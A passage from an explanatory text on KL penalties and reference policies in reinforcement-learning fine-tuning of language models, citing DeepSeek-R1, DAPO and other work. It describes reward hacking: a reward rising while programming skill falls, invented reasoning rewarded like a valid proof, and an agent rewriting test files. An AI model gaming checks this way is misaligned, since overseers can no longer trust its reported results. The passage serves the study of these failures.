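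DeepSeek ran the last stage of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps and used the preference rewards only in the final 400, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), graphs this effect. Over about 700 steps, the helpfulness reward rises while the share of Codeforces programming problems that the model solves on its first attempt falls. The axis for this share runs from 28% to 36%, so the fall was at most about eight percentage points.

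This is a rare published example of a reward rising while performance falls during the development of a major model. But the graph shows a single run, plotted against training steps instead of KL divergence, and the helpfulness model was not meant to predict success at programming problems. The policy may have become more helpful in conversation while losing some programming skill.

### Removing the KL penalty

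Where answers can be verified, many developers now score them with rules or tests instead of a learned reward model, which removes one of the main reasons for a KL penalty. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped both the learned reward model and the penalty in *DAPO* (2025). They argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point. Their method raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50, but the published breakdown covers five other techniques and not the removal of the penalty. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), which trains models to reason over long documents, also omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

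*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a benefit from removing the penalty even though a language model graded the answers against a list of criteria. Results on some criteria became clearly worse as training went on with the penalty, but not without it. The evaluation also relied on such criteria, so this comparison does not show that people would have preferred the answers.

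An automated check is still a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check of the final answer ignores how the policy reached it, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a valid proof. An agent with access to the test files may rewrite the tests. Removing the KL penalty is therefore safer when the check is hard to cheat.

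### Moving the reference policy

Other developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with a recent version of the policy being tuned. DeepSeek did this every 400 steps for R1, to balance exploration against stability over thousands of steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that with a fixed reference policy, the penalty can eventually dominate the training objective, so that the tuned policy hardly improves any more. Resetting the reference policy lets training continue. Nie and colleagues use a gradual version, in which the reference is a moving average of the initial model and later ones.

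The formula for the optimal policy shows what a reset does to the penalty. If the first round reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). A second round that starts from this policy, with the same reward and the same β, multiplies by exp(r(y)/β) again. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β),

which is the result of a single round with a penalty of β/k. Twenty rounds at β = 0.1 thus have the same effect as one round at β = 0.005. In Gans's example with a good, a fair and a bad answer, the bad answer's share is 4% after the first round and 69% after the twentieth, although no single round moves the policy by more than about 0.2 nats. Real training may stop short of the optimum in each round, but the danger is the same. A developer who resets the reference policy should also measure drift from the original one, unless the reward is reliable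 everywhere or new comparisons correct it between rounds.

### Where learned reward models remain

Developers still rely on learned reward models where no program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes scoring answers with a set of reward models and keeps a KL penalty, but DeepSeek adjusts the penalty's strength because different subjects benefit from different values. The usual estimate of the KL divergence is biased because the sampled answers come from a slightly older version of the policy, so DeepSeek corrects it by reweighting the answers to match the current version.

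*Rufus-Air* (September 2026), a training recipe for an open language model, ends with RLHF against a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. The developers lowered positive scores for overlong answers. They also filtered the prompts, because training on the full set had noticeably weakened other abilities, especially programming. Every five steps, they checked the reward on a separate set of prompts. This check can show whether a gain carries over to new prompts, but not whether people would agree that the answers had improved.
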